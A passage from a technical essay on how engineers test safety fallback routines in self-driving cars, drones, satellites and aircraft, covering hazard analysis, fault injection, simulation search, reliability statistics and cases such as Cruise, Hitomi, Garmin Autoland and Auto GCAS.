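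For the fourth step, *STPA Scenarios New Approach* (Thomas, 2017) lists possible causes of an unsafe command, including an incorrect process model, missing feedback and wrong information from outside. The Cruise crash involved all three. The software located the pedestrian on the wrong side of the car, the lidars could detect only her leg, and the map mislabelled the lane. An analyst looking for missing feedback would have had to ask which sensor could detect a person under the car.

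The first row of the table is easy to fill in after reading about the crash. Before the crash, an analyst might have written "a person is near the car" and considered the danger covered, because the car made an emergency stop after a frontal impact. STPA provides the questions, but the analyst still has to think of the contexts. A fairer test would be to give analysts who have never heard of the crash a description of the routine and count how many list a person under the car.

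Engineers can rely less on imagination if they systematically combine the values of the process model. Suppose they use five values for the place of impact (front, rear, left, right, unknown), three for the object struck (person, vehicle, unknown), three for the space beneath the car (clear, occupied, unknown), and three for the car's position (traffic lane, road edge, level crossing). That makes 135 combinations, few enough to review by hand. They include a side impact with a person while the space beneath the car is unknown, so the engineers can find this case without imagining a Nissan throwing a pedestrian across two lanes. If they leave out the space beneath the car, none of the remaining 45 combinations reveals the danger.

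### Looking for triggering conditions

ISO 21448, an international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF) of road vehicles, covers hazards that arise without a fault. Engineers look for *functional insufficiencies*, which are weaknesses in what the system can do or in what its specification requires, and for *triggering conditions*, the circumstances that turn such a weakness into dangerous behavior. The table of contents published by ISO (2022) has separate sections on planning software, on sensors and actuators, and on foreseeable misuse.

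A triggering condition is different from the trigger that starts a fallback routine. In the Cruise crash, the trigger was the collision, and the triggering condition was a person lying where the lidars could barely detect her.

If the remaining risk is too high, engineers can improve components or restrict what the system does, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025). They then test the changed system against the limit they set for acceptable risk.

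In *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025) applied the standard to the braking fallback described earlier, which a remotely driven car uses when it loses its radio link. They argue that a fallback that can't deal safely with foreseeable traffic has an "insufficiency of specification", meaning that the fault lies in what the designers specified rather than in how the car carries it out.

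To find out whether rear-end collisions are plausible, the test used about 186,000 starting scenes of one vehicle following another, taken from drone recordings of a straight city road. In the simulation, the leading vehicle braked at once, and the driver behind braked at 3.41 metres per second squared after a fixed reaction time. The table shows the share of scenes that ended in a collision.

| Reaction time of the driver behind | Leading vehicle brakes at 3.41 m/s² | Leading vehicle brakes half as hard |
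|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 0.9% | 0.01% |
| 1.0 seconds | 8.1% | 1.1% |
| 1.5 seconds | 27.4% | 6.2% |
| 2.0 seconds | 49.0% | 19.1% |
| 2.5 seconds | 65.1% | 37.4% |

These percentages are not crash rates, because the simulation doesn't cover how often a car loses its link or has someone close behind it, and many scenes are successive video frames of the same two vehicles. For example, all 63 scenes that ended in a collision even with an instant reaction came from one pair. The results do show that this fallback can cause a collision in ordinary city traffic, without any unusual chain of events. Gentler braking reduces the danger from behind, but the car takes longer to stop and is more likely to hit something ahead.

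Both methods produce lists of contexts that engineers can turn into tests. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes automating this step for emergency maneuvers by generating test scenarios directly from a combined STPA and risk analysis.

### Staging the emergency

Engineers can use fault injection to trigger a fallback as often as they like without waiting for a real fault. They can cut a sensor's signal, delay its messages or replace its readings with false ones. But they choose the faults, so they mostly test the emergencies they have already thought of.

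They also tend to inject one fault at a time into a system that is otherwise running normally. In the sample of software failures that Yuan and colleagues studied, 77 percent required more than one event, such as starting a service and then losing a connection, and the order of events mattered in 88 percent of those. Three events or fewer were enough to cause 90 percent of all the failures. Testing pairs and triples of faults in different orders is therefore worthwhile, at least for software of this kind, and the flaws on Qantas 72 and the Malaysia Airlines 777 suggest the same for aircraft.

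Engineers can inject faults into anything from a pure simulation to a real car on a test track. In *hardware-in-the-loop* testing, they connect the vehicle's real computers to simulated sensors and a simulated road. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) also tests two setups with a moving vehicle. One simulates all the sensor data. The other, called *mixed reality*, inserts virtual obstacles into the real sensor data.

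| Test | What is real | What it can reproduce | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software simulation | The driving software | Thousands of dangerous scenes, repeated exactly | Sensor noise, computer delays, the behavior of tyres and brakes |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | The vehicle's computers as well | Overloads, timing errors, lost power or connections | How a real scene appears to a real sensor |
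| Moving vehicle, simulated sensors | The whole vehicle's motion | Real braking and steering | How a real scene appears to a real sensor |
| Mixed reality | The vehicle's motion and most of its sensor data | Near-collisions with people who aren't there | Physical contact |
| Closed-course trial | Vehicle, sensors and road, with dummies for people | A body under the car, bumps, wheelspin | Rare combinations, dense traffic, a stranded fleet |

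Lambertenghi and colleagues ran hundreds of matched tests with a small model car on indoor tracks. They found that unrealistic sensor data changed the car's behavior more than unrealistic motion did, and that mixed reality reproduced real failures best. A model car in a laboratory is only a rough guide to a full-size car in traffic, but interviews with test engineers at several companies support the concern about sensors. According to *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a simulator good enough for testing a car's planning may be unsuitable for testing its perception. The software can also behave differently once engineers compress it to fit the car's computer.

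Many simulators give the driving software the position of every object directly. If such a simulator had been used to recreate the Cruise crash, the software would have received the pedestrian's position in front of the car, recorded a frontal impact and kept the car where it was, so the routine would have passed. A test would have had to reproduce what the lidars detected to make the routine fail.

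A closed-course trial could have found the dangerous context without reproducing the whole crash. Engineers could have placed a dummy partly under the front of a stationary car, fed the software the signals of a collision and checked whether the car drove off. Repeating the test 50 times with the dummy's legs in different positions might have taken a few days.

### Searching for failures by computer

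Engineers can run far more tests in a simulator than on a track, but most random tests won't include a dangerous context. Suppose a vehicle is following dangerously closely in one of every 10,000 demands on the fallback, and the fallback causes a collision in half of those cases. Engineers would need an average of 20,000 random runs to see one collision.

With *importance sampling*, they make the dangerous context more common and then correct for it. If *p*(*x*) is the probability of a situation *x* in real traffic and *q*(*x*) its probability in the altered simulation, each failure counts with the weight *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*). The estimated chance of failure over *N* runs is then

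*P* ≈ (1/*N*) × (sum of *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) over all runs that fail)

In the example, engineers could put a close follower into half of 1,000 runs. About 250 of the runs would end in a collision. Each collision has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002/1,000, which is 1 in 20,000. This is the right answer, and the engineers also have 250 collisions to study, when 1,000 ordinary runs would probably have produced none. But the estimate depends on knowing *p*. If close followers are ten times as common as the engineers assumed, the true risk is ten times the estimate.

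In practice, engineers often don't know which situations to make more common. *Adaptive stress testing* searches for them with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward:

1. At each moment of a simulated drive, the program adds a small disturbance, such as an error in the measured position of a nearby vehicle.
2. It loses points for each disturbance, and loses more for an unlikely one.
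3. If the drive ends without a collision, it gets a further penalty, which grows with the smallest distance between the vehicles.
4. It adjusts its strategy to lose fewer points, and tries again.

Over many runs, the program learns to cause collisions by using the most likely disturbances it can find. It needs no access to the driving software's code.

In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tried this on the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck from Torc Robotics, which supported the study. In the test scenario, a vehicle cut in front of the truck on a highway. They compared adaptive stress testing with random tests and with a second search method, *diffusion-based failure sampling*. This method generates many sequences of errors, keeps the 30 percent that bring the vehicles closest together,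 trains a generative model on them, and repeats.

| Method | Training runs | Test runs | Test runs ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | None | 2,000 | 0 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 1,000 | 300 | 94.6% |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | 1,000 | 300 | 3.1% |

The 94.6 percent measures how well the program had learned to cause collisions, and is weak evidence of how dangerous the truck is. The program's collisions followed similar patterns. The diffusion method found only nine collisions in its test runs, but they were more varied and resulted from much more likely errors. In four of the nine, the truck physically could not have braked hard enough to avoid the collision. Warner and colleagues classify the other five as failures of the planning software.

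They did not test any of the collisions outside simulation. Their tests covered normal driving rather than a fallback routine, and the only disturbance was an error in another vehicle's position. A search limited to such errors could not have made a pedestrian disappear from the software's tracking, as happened in San Francisco. According to *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026), users of such methods generally choose for themselves what the search can vary, without basing the choice directly on crash records.

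### Drone fallbacks tested in simulation and in flight

In *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026) directly tested the fallback routines in Drone Response, software for search-and-rescue drones that their research group had developed over eight years. They used a form of *fuzzing*, which means running software with many varied inputs to see what goes wrong, and then checked the results with real flights.

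They first listed hazards, such as a drone ignoring a pilot who tries to take over. They used this list to choose which flight modes, commands, delays and disturbances to combine. They also wrote a decision tree to judge each flight automatically, because a drone that completes its mission after the pilot has told it to stop fails the test.

The computer flew 11,160 simulated missions in 248 hours, and 77 failed. Chambers and colleagues grouped the failures into 11 distinct problems. After reviewing the logs with the system's lead software architect, they judged that eight were real and three came from mistakes in the decision tree.

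They then tried to reproduce six of the eight with a real drone, leaving out one because they could not control the satellite signals and another because it could have caused a crash. Four of the six occurred in flight:

- After a command to land, a hovering drone began to descend but then flew on to its next waypoint.
- During takeoff, a drone ignored the pilot's attempt to take control.
- During takeoff, a drone ignored a command to return to its launch point.
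- A drone switched rapidly between landing and automatic flight, and nearly crashed before the pilot intervened.

In the other two flights, the drone responded correctly to the pilot. Both problems involved a geofence, a virtual boundary that the drone must not cross, and the simulator apparently modelled it badly. Even the lead architect had missed this when reviewing detailed logs, so designers should treat a failure found only in simulation as unconfirmed until someone has reproduced it.

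Timing mattered here too, as on Qantas 72. In simulation, the drone failed to respond to every attempt to take control within a second of the chosen point in the takeoff. It failed to respond to 65 percent of attempts between one and five seconds after that point, but responded to all later ones, so a test that waited six seconds would have missed the fault. The team had not known that the command worked reliably only after the autopilot had changed flight modes.

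In 18 months of ordinary testing, with thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of real flights, the developers had found only one of the eight problems that the search found. This is a strong result for a single system, but the people who ran the search knew that system very well. A team new to the software might have chosen less useful hazards.

Engineers can filter out some false alarms before track testing. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes running each failing test in three different simulators and treating it as a real defect only if it fails in all of them. This can discard a real failure that only one simulator models accurately. It also can't catch a dangerous routine that passes because simulated conditions are easier than real ones, which *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) calls false confidence.

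### Error handlers that nobody had run

Some fallback code fails for the simpler reason that nobody has run it properly before it is needed. The best-known evidence comes from Yuan and colleagues, who traced 92 percent of the catastrophic failures in their sample to wrongly handled errors. They sampled at random from thousands of reports, leaving out minor problems and anything from before 2010.

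Among the failures that weren't catastrophic, the share was only 25 percent. The catastrophic ones that came from wrongly handled errors divide as follows:

| Fault in the error-handling code | Share of the 48 catastrophic failures |
|---|---|
| Obvious without knowing the program, such as an empty handler | 35% |
| Specific to the program, but certain to appear if a test runs the code | 23% |
| Complex, because the developers had not foreseen the situation | 34% |

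The first two rows make up the 58 percent of cases that simple tests or reviews could have caught. With only 48 cases, that figure has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, and 21 of the cases came from one program, HBase.

Yuan and colleagues recommend that testers start from an error handler and work backward to a test that reaches it. The usual method, which is to start a system, inject errors and see what happens, can miss the many handlers that run only after a rare series of events. They also wrote a small program that checks for obvious faults such as empty handlers. In nine widely used systems, it found 121 new bugs and 379 examples of bad practice, and raised 115 false alarms.

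For a vehicle, the equivalent is to list every action the fallback can take and write at least one test that forces each one. These tests would catch a routine that doesn't work at all, but they would not have been enough for Cruise, whose cars could pull over, or for Qantas 72, where the memory routine handled most spikes correctly. Those flaws belong in the complex third of the table.

### Hitomi's thruster settings

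Testing a fallback before release also isn't enough if someone changes it afterward. Hitomi, a Japanese X-ray satellite that cost $273 million (Scientific American, *What Killed Japan's Hitomi X-Ray Satellite?*), broke apart on 26 March 2016, less than six weeks after launch. The Japanese space agency's *Hitomi Experience Report* (JAXA, 2016) traces the loss to wrong settings in the satellite's last fallback.

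Hitomi normally turned by changing the speed of heavy wheels inside it. That morning, its software wrongly calculated that the satellite was slowly rotating and used the wheels to correct this, which actually made it rotate. A star-tracking camera measured the true direction, but the software was programmed to ignore the camera if its reading differed from the software's estimate by more than one degree. After about six hours, the wheels reached their limit. The satellite then switched to a safe mode that uses thrusters to stop any rotation and point the solar panels at the Sun.

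Four weeks earlier, operators had sent new thruster settings, because extending a long boom had changed the satellite's balance. One software tool calculated 24 numbers, six of them negative, and an operator had to type them into a second tool without the minus signs. The operator, who was doing this task for the first time and had no manual, left the minus signs in.

JAXA gives a simplified example of the effect. To turn the satellite one way, thrusters 2 and 4 should fire for 100 units of time, but with the wrong signs the software calculated −100 for both and 0 for thrusters 1 and 3. A step meant to save fuel then subtracted the lowest value, −100, from all four. This replaced the impossible negative times with plausible ones, 0 for thrusters 2 and 4 and 100 for thrusters 1 and 3, which would turn the satellite the opposite way.

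As a result, the safe mode made the satellite spin faster until its solar panels broke off. JAXA estimates that the panels could withstand a spin of about 150 degrees per second, or one turn every 2.4 seconds. This was a misfire, because the satellite really was out of control when the safe mode started.

Hitomi also had a gentler safe mode that used the wheels. A separate Sun sensor could have triggered that mode hours earlier, but the designers had decided not to use the sensor that way. Its field of view was narrow, and they wanted to avoid false activations that would interrupt observations.

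Tests before launch could not have caught the wrong thruster settings, because nobody had calculated them yet. But the company that prepared the settings had a simulator for checking them. One operator asked another to run it without mentioning that the settings had changed, and nobody verified the result. JAXA then ordered the settings sent without noticing that the check was missing. After the loss, JAXA ran a simulation with the same wrong settings, and the simulated satellite sped up until it was spinning fast enough to break its panels.

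## How much testing would show that a fallback works?

One simulated run would have exposed Hitomi's wrong thruster settings, because the safe mode failed every time with those settings. A routine that fails once in a hundred uses is much harder to catch, because it passes most of its tests. Engineers can calculate how many successes in a row would rule out a given failure rate, but fallback failures tend to violate the assumptions behind the calculation.

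### Counting successes

Suppose a routine fails on a fraction *p* of its demands. It handles any one demand with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* demands in a row with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, engineers need a run so long that a routine failing at rate *p* would complete it at most 5 percent of the time:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

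For a limit of 1 percent, *n* is 299. As a shortcut, *n* is about 3/*p*. The table assumes, for illustration, that a car needs its fallback once every 100,000 miles and that a fleet has 1,000 cars, each driven 50,000 miles a year.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Demands without a failure | Miles | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails on fewer than 10% of demands | 29 | 2.9 million | 3 weeks |
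| Fewer than 1% | 299 | 30 million | 7 months |
| Fewer than 0.1% | 2,995 | 300 million | 6 years |
| Fewer than 0.01% | 29,956 | 3 billion | 60 years |

At that rate, the five million miles that Cruise had driven before its crash would have included about 50 demands on the fallback. Even if the fallback had worked all 50 times, that would rule out only failure rates above 5.8 percent.

A single failure raises the number of demands needed to support the 1 percent claim from 299 to 473. Even a routine that fails on only 0.1 percent of demands has a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 299. The result also applies only to the version that engineers tested, and a company will update its software many times in six years.

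"95 percent confidence" typically means that software worse than the limit has at most a 5 percent chance of passing every test, as Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. It is easy to misread as meaning that a routine that has passed is 95 percent likely to be good enough. But if nearly all the routines a company tests are bad, most of those that pass may be bad too.

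### When many demands count as one

The formula assumes that the demands are independent and that they resemble the ones the routine will face later. Salako and Zhao consider independence reasonable when demands are rare and both the software and its surroundings effectively reset between them. Those conditions describe isolated tyre failures on different cars fairly well, but not the San Francisco blackout, in which one event stopped Waymo's cars nearly 1,600 times.

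Successes can share a cause too. Suppose a company has recorded 300 successful confirmation checks at dark traffic lights, 30 in each of ten small outages. If the outcome depends mainly on the size of the outage, the company has about ten independent observations, not 300. Ten successes rule out only failure rates above 26 percent, and they provide little evidence about an outage larger than any of the ten.

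The other assumption, that tests resemble real use, fails when a company changes where or how it operates. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) notes that engineers could not measure a program's reliability in one environment and use it to predict reliability in another. For a robotaxi company, 299 successful pullovers on city streets are weak evidence that pullovers will work on motorways.

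Even a representative sample can miss a rare context. Suppose someone is lying under the car in one of every 1,000 demands, and the routine always drives off. The chance that this context never comes up in 299 demands is 74 percent. The claim that the failure rate is below 1 percent would still be true, since the real rate is 0.1 percent, but every failure would involve driving over a person. The formula doesn't account for how much harm each failure does.

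Engineers who know about such a context can test it directly. With 299 staged trials, each with a dummy under the car, they could support a claim of less than 1 percent failure in that context. To collect the same number of trials on the road, the fleet would need 299,000 demands, or about 30 billion miles. But the engineers choose the dummy's positions, and if real people end up in other positions, the trials don't represent the danger.

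### Equipment that sits idle

Engineers who build emergency shutdown systems and other dormant equipment have a standard way of calculating how often it will be broken when someone needs it. If a part breaks at a rate of *λ* per hour and nobody notices until the next test, the chance that it breaks between tests *T* hours apart is about *λT*. A break is equally likely at any point in the interval, so on average the part stays broken for half of it. The average probability of failure on demand is therefore about

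*PFD* ≈ *λT* / 2

If a part breaks once per million hours and is tested every year, the probability that it will fail when needed is about 0.004. With a test every ten years, the probability is about 0.04. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, requires a probability below 0.001 for functions at its second-highest safety level, which for this part would mean a test about every 12 weeks. A car that checks the part every morning would reduce the probability to about 0.00001.

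Frequent tests work so well because the fault they look for develops over time, and a repair removes it. If a routine was designed to take the wrong action, the error is present from the first day, and periodic tests don't reveal it. If a technician had triggered Cruise's pullover every morning in an empty depot, the car would have pulled over correctly each time. The next table adds a design error that makes the routine's action wrong for 2 percent of demands.

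| Time between tests | Chance that the part is broken | Chance that the fallback fails, including the design error |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.04% | 2.0% |
| One year | 0.4% | 2.4% |
| Ten years | 4% | 6% |

Monthly tests almost eliminate the risk from broken parts but do not reduce the 2 percent. A company that reports only the middle column could honestly claim a failure rate one-fiftieth of the real one.

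To estimate the 2 percent, engineers have to go back to counting outcomes over many realistic demands. IEC 61508 recommends this kind of statistical testing for software, most strongly at its highest safety level, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. The standard also notes that demonstrating extremely high reliability this way is very difficult.

### Was Qantas 72 within the limit?

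Aviation regulators set limits per flight hour instead of per demand. Under the European guidance that applied to the A330, a failure with "catastrophic" effects, such as the loss of the aircraft, should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. The limit for "hazardous" effects, which include serious injuries to a relatively small proportion of those on board, is once in ten million hours.

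The ATSB classified the Qantas 72 dive as hazardous. It considered a worse outcome very unlikely, partly because the elevators had already moved almost as far as the two protections could move them, and partly because the protections were weaker or inactive near the ground. The flaw had caused one known dive in more than 28 million flight hours:

1 / 28,000,000 ≈ 3.6 in 100 million per flight hour

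The limit in the guidance is 10 in 100 million, and the observed rate was about a third of that. Even so, the ATSB called the flaw "still very undesirable" and a significant threat to the people on board.

This arithmetic is a weak defence of the certification process. With only one dive, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 17 per 100 million flight hours, and the upper part of that range is over the limit. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate was below the limit would have taken about 30 million flight hours without a dive, or 47 million with one, and the fleet hadn't flown enough after 16 years of service.

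No one had predicted this rate either. It was about 36 times Airbus's limit of one in a billion per flight hour, which covered only two data units failing together. If one in a billion had been the rate for all causes, the chance of seeing even one dive in 28 million hours would have been less than 3 percent. American guidance from 1988 had warned that it was not feasible to assess how many software errors remain after development and testing. Certification therefore relied on a careful development process rather than on a failure rate for software mistakes.

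The hourly rate also combines how often the data unit goes wrong with how well the fallback copes when it does. The ATSB found three known episodes of this data-spike fault in more than 128 million hours of unit operation. One led to a dive, and in another the crew quickly switched off the unit's air data, so the routine had little opportunity to fail. The routine looks poor when measured per episode, although three episodes are far too few for a reliable rate. It looks good per spike, since it blocked nearly all of them, and excellent per flight hour, mainly because the data units were so reliable.

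All three figures describe the same software. The hourly rate, by which the A330 was very safe, suits a passenger deciding whether to board, but an engineer deciding whether to trust the fallback needs the rate per episode. If a bad batch of data units had made the fault ten times as common, the hourly rate would have risen to about 36 in 100 million, well over the limit, without any change to the routine. A poor automated-driving fallback can likewise have good figures per mile if its emergencies are rare.

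### What simulation can add

A computer can run 2,995 simulated demands in a few days or less, so the number of tests is no longer the main obstacle. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), revisiting their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, wrote that fast, cheap computers had made very long tests feasible. The doubt was now about the test equipment and the *oracle*, the person or program that decides whether each run passed.

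In the drone tests by Chambers and colleagues, some false alarms came from the program that judged the flights and others came from the simulator. Engineers can discover a false alarm by investigating it, but a test that wrongly passes is more dangerous because nobody investigates it.

More simulator runs don't reduce doubt about whether the simulator can reproduce the failure that matters. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that it can't. After a million successful runs, that chance is still at least 5 percent. At that point, engineers would learn more from a few dozen trials on a track than from another million simulated runs.

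### What engineers believe before the test

In *Bayesian* statistics, engineers start with a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, called the *prior*, and update it after each test result. This lets them combine test results with other evidence, such as a simple design or a good record with similar products.

Littlewood and Strigini showed in 1993 how little testing alone can establish about a program's reliability. If a program has run for *t* hours without failing, and the assessor started with no particular belief about its reliability, there is a 50:50 chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing. For even odds of a billion hours without a failure, it would first have to run for a billion hours without one, or about 114,000 years. Those hours can be split across a fleet, but most projects would still fall short by several orders of magnitude.

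An assessor who wants to claim more has to start with a strong belief, and Littlewood and Strigini found little to justify one. If a development method has produced *n* successful products out of *n*, and the assessor again starts with no particular belief, the chance that the next one succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the next product still has a 1 in 12 chance of falling short. A mathematical proof can show that software matches its specification, but the specification may be wrong about the world. On Air France 447, the stall warning stopped as specified, so such a proof would not have helped.

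Expert judgment has the same weakness. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, expect it to remain important because much of the uncertainty comes from gaps in knowledge. But even a small doubt about an expert's estimate can add more to the chance of failure than the estimate itself. Suppose an expert is 90 percent sure that a routine fails on fewer than 1 percent of demands. If the expert is wrong, the routine could, in the worst case, fail every time. The overall chance of failure could then be as high as 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1, or about 11 percent, with 10 of those points coming from the doubt.

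Experts also have little feedback to learn from. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was recording how often properties that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false. Airbus's specialists learned of the flaw in their algorithm only from an accident more than 15 years after they designed it.

Some practitioners object to putting any probability on design mistakes. They think that estimating these numbers wastes effort and tempts people to deceive themselves, and they would rather require better engineering practices. Littlewood and Strigini replied that choosing between practices also means judging which one leads to fewer accidents, which is a judgment about probability even if nobody writes down a number. Their argument is the better one, provided that the assessor also states how uncertain the number is.

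### Assuming the worst

Bishop and colleagues introduced *conservative Bayesian inference* so that assessments would rely less on beliefs that nobody can justify. The assessor states only a few beliefs, such as the chance that the failure rate is below one in a million. The method then finds the prior consistent with those beliefs that makes the software look worst.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculated how this caution affects the amount of testing needed. Their example is a claim that software has a 99 percent chance of handling its next 46 demands. The ordinary method starts from a *uniform* prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. In the conservative versions, the assessor divides the possible rates into three ranges and gives each the same probability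 as the uniform prior does, but makes no assumption about how that probability is spread within the range. The boundary in the table separates the two higher ranges.

| Starting belief | Demands needed with no failures | Total demands needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 4,602 | 9,229 |
| Worst case, boundary at 1 in 10,000 | 46,861 | 52,320 |
| Worst case, boundary at 1 in 100,000 | 40,440 | 62,567 |

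A cautious analysis requires about ten times as much testing. If the fallback is called on once every 100,000 miles, the failure-free distance required rises from 460 million miles to more than four billion. With some boundaries, a single failure makes the claim impossible to support, however many successes follow.

These totals include the demands before the failure. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work showing that it is more conservative to keep the whole record and assume that the fix changed nothing than to restart the count from zero after the fix.

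The answer still depends heavily on the starting beliefs. A uniform prior gives a 50 percent chance that the routine fails on more than half of its demands, which few engineers would believe about a finished product. A more favourable prior would shorten the test, but someone has to justify it. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that the prior strongly influences the result for very high reliability targets.

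A long run of successes can even reduce confidence. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, show this for an assessor who suspects that the results may not be independent. The tests might all be unusually easy, for example, or the oracle might miss failures. A simplified example with invented numbers has three possibilities:

- *Good routine*: it fails once in 100,000 demands, and the tests work. The assessor starts out 75 percent sure of this.
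- *Bad routine, working tests*: it fails once in 1,000 demands. This starts at 20 percent.
- *Bad routine, useless tests*: it passes every test whatever its real failure rate. This starts at 5 percent.

| Tests passed without a failure | Probability that the routine is good |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 5,000 | 93% |
| 100,000 | 85% |
| 300,000 | 43% |

The first few thousand successes almost rule out a bad routine with working tests. After 300,000 tests without a failure, useless tests become the more likely explanation, because even the good routine should have failed about three times.

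The decline depends on the assumption that even a good routine sometimes fails. Salako and Zhao find that confidence doesn't collapse in this way if the software might have no faults, which is conceivable for a simple nuclear shutdown system. They don't expect automated-driving software to be fault-free, because it relies on imperfect machine learning. In their automated-vehicle example, a few failures among many successes can eventually justify more confidence than a perfect record, because the failures are evidence that the tests can detect a failure.

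Engineers can get that evidence before a real failure by putting a deliberately faulty version of the routine through the same tests. If a version with Cruise's old rule for side impacts passes, the tests can't detect that kind of misfire, so the current version's passing them is no evidence that it avoids the problem.

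## Which designs make a misfire less likely?

Testing can expose a fallback that fails often, but it can rarely prove that one almost never fails, so designers also need a structure with fewer ways to fail. Two aircraft fallbacks with quite different designs have worked in real emergencies.

### The first emergency landing by Garmin Autoland

On 25 October 1999, a Learjet crashed in South Dakota, killing all six people aboard. Its cabin had lost pressure, and the pilots had not answered controllers for nearly four hours. According to the aviation news publication The Air Current, the crash inspired Emergency Autoland, a system that lands an aircraft when its pilot can't. The avionics manufacturer Garmin obtained the first certification for it in 2020.

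Anyone aboard can start Emergency Autoland by pressing a button, according to the *Emergency Autoland Overview*, a notice from the FAA, the American aviation regulator. The software can also start it after detecting erratic flying, or after an automatic emergency descent, if the pilot doesn't respond to a check. The system then chooses an airport based on weather, wind, runway length and whether there is a control tower. It flies there by GPS, lands and brakes to a stop on the runway.

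On 20 December 2025, a King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop, was climbing through 23,000 feet (7,000 metres) after leaving Aspen, Colorado, when its cabin rapidly lost pressure. The two pilots, the only people on board, put on oxygen masks. The emergency descent mode started automatically, followed by Autoland. The aircraft landed safely near Denver about 36 minutes after takeoff, according to AOPA's *King Air autolands in Colorado*.

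The pilots had been conscious throughout. In *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation*, Thurber quotes the operator's reasons for leaving the system on: cloud, mountains, ice, an unexplained loss of pressure and its "binary (all-or-nothing) function". The operator added that the pilots were ready to take over if the system malfunctioned.

Meanwhile the aircraft kept announcing "pilot incapacitation" by radio. One of the pilots reported the pressure loss on the emergency frequency, but the pilots couldn't change frequencies without cancelling Autoland. The tower controller treated the King Air as if it had no radio and cleared it to land on any runway. The FAA's first statement, quoted in AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)*, also said the pilot had lost communication with controllers.

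Strictly speaking, this was a false activation that ended well. The descent mode responded to a real loss of pressure, but Autoland is for incapacitated pilots, and these two weren't incapacitated. By the FAA's description, they must have let the check for a response lapse, and the operator didn't explain in its statement whether they did so deliberately. Garmin could easily make the radio message more accurate by having it report that nobody had responded, which is what the system measured, instead of a medical conclusion.

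Ryan reported in *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* that the FAA was investigating. A reader replying to that article objected that the aircraft had spent about ten minutes at 18,000 feet crossing a mountain range without cabin pressure, when lower ground to the west would have allowed a faster descent. AOPA's tracking data confirm that it flew level at that altitude over high terrain. The pilots could tolerate this with masks on, but someone without oxygen would have needed to descend sooner.

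In January 2026 the FAA said it might update training and procedures, depending on its findings. AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshaping General Aviation Market* (2026), published in June, mentions no findings and reports only that Garmin said it was learning from the event. By October more than 2,500 aircraft had the system, but Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, still counted only one real-world activation. Because that activation succeeded, we can rule out failure rates above 95 percent, but no lower ones.

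Autoland also didn't have to meet the strictest reliability standards. Garmin's Phil Straub told The Air Current that losing the pilot is already a "post-catastrophic" event, after which the chances of a good outcome are low. Regulators generally accepted that an emergency-only system could therefore be less reliable than the automatic landing systems on airliners. The flight manual limits Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation.

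The argument is sound for the emergency it describes, but it doesn't apply when the pilots are conscious. As an invented example, if Autoland crashes once in 100 landings and an aircraft with nobody able to fly it crashes 90 times in 100, the system cuts the risk ninetyfold. If two alert pilots with a manageable fault would crash once in 1,000 flights, leaving the same system on makes the flight ten times as dangerous. The King Air crew, in cloud and ice with an unexplained fault, faced a risk somewhere in between, and we can't tell from one safe landing whether they chose the safer option.

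### A fallback that waits until the last moment

Fighter pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are unconscious, disoriented or distracted. Between 1992 and 2004 the US Air Force had 34 such F-16 accidents, which killed 24 people, according to an Air Force tester quoted by DefenceTalk. The automatic ground collision avoidance system, or Auto GCAS, is a fallback for these cases. It continuously predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at 5 g and then returns control to the pilot.

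Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a student who lost consciousness while flying an F-16 in a turn of more than 8 g. The plane fell from over three miles up to below 4,400 feet (1,340 metres), and was less than four seconds from the ground when the system pulled it out of the dive.

The designers of the ground collision avoidance system gave it three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere with the pilot's flying, and prevent collisions. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which accompanies open-source versions of the software, explains why preventing collisions comes last even though it is the system's purpose. If the system can't verify the aircraft's attitude, it has to switch itself off because it might pull the aircraft toward the ground. And if it keeps interrupting pilots, they turn it off and lose its protection.

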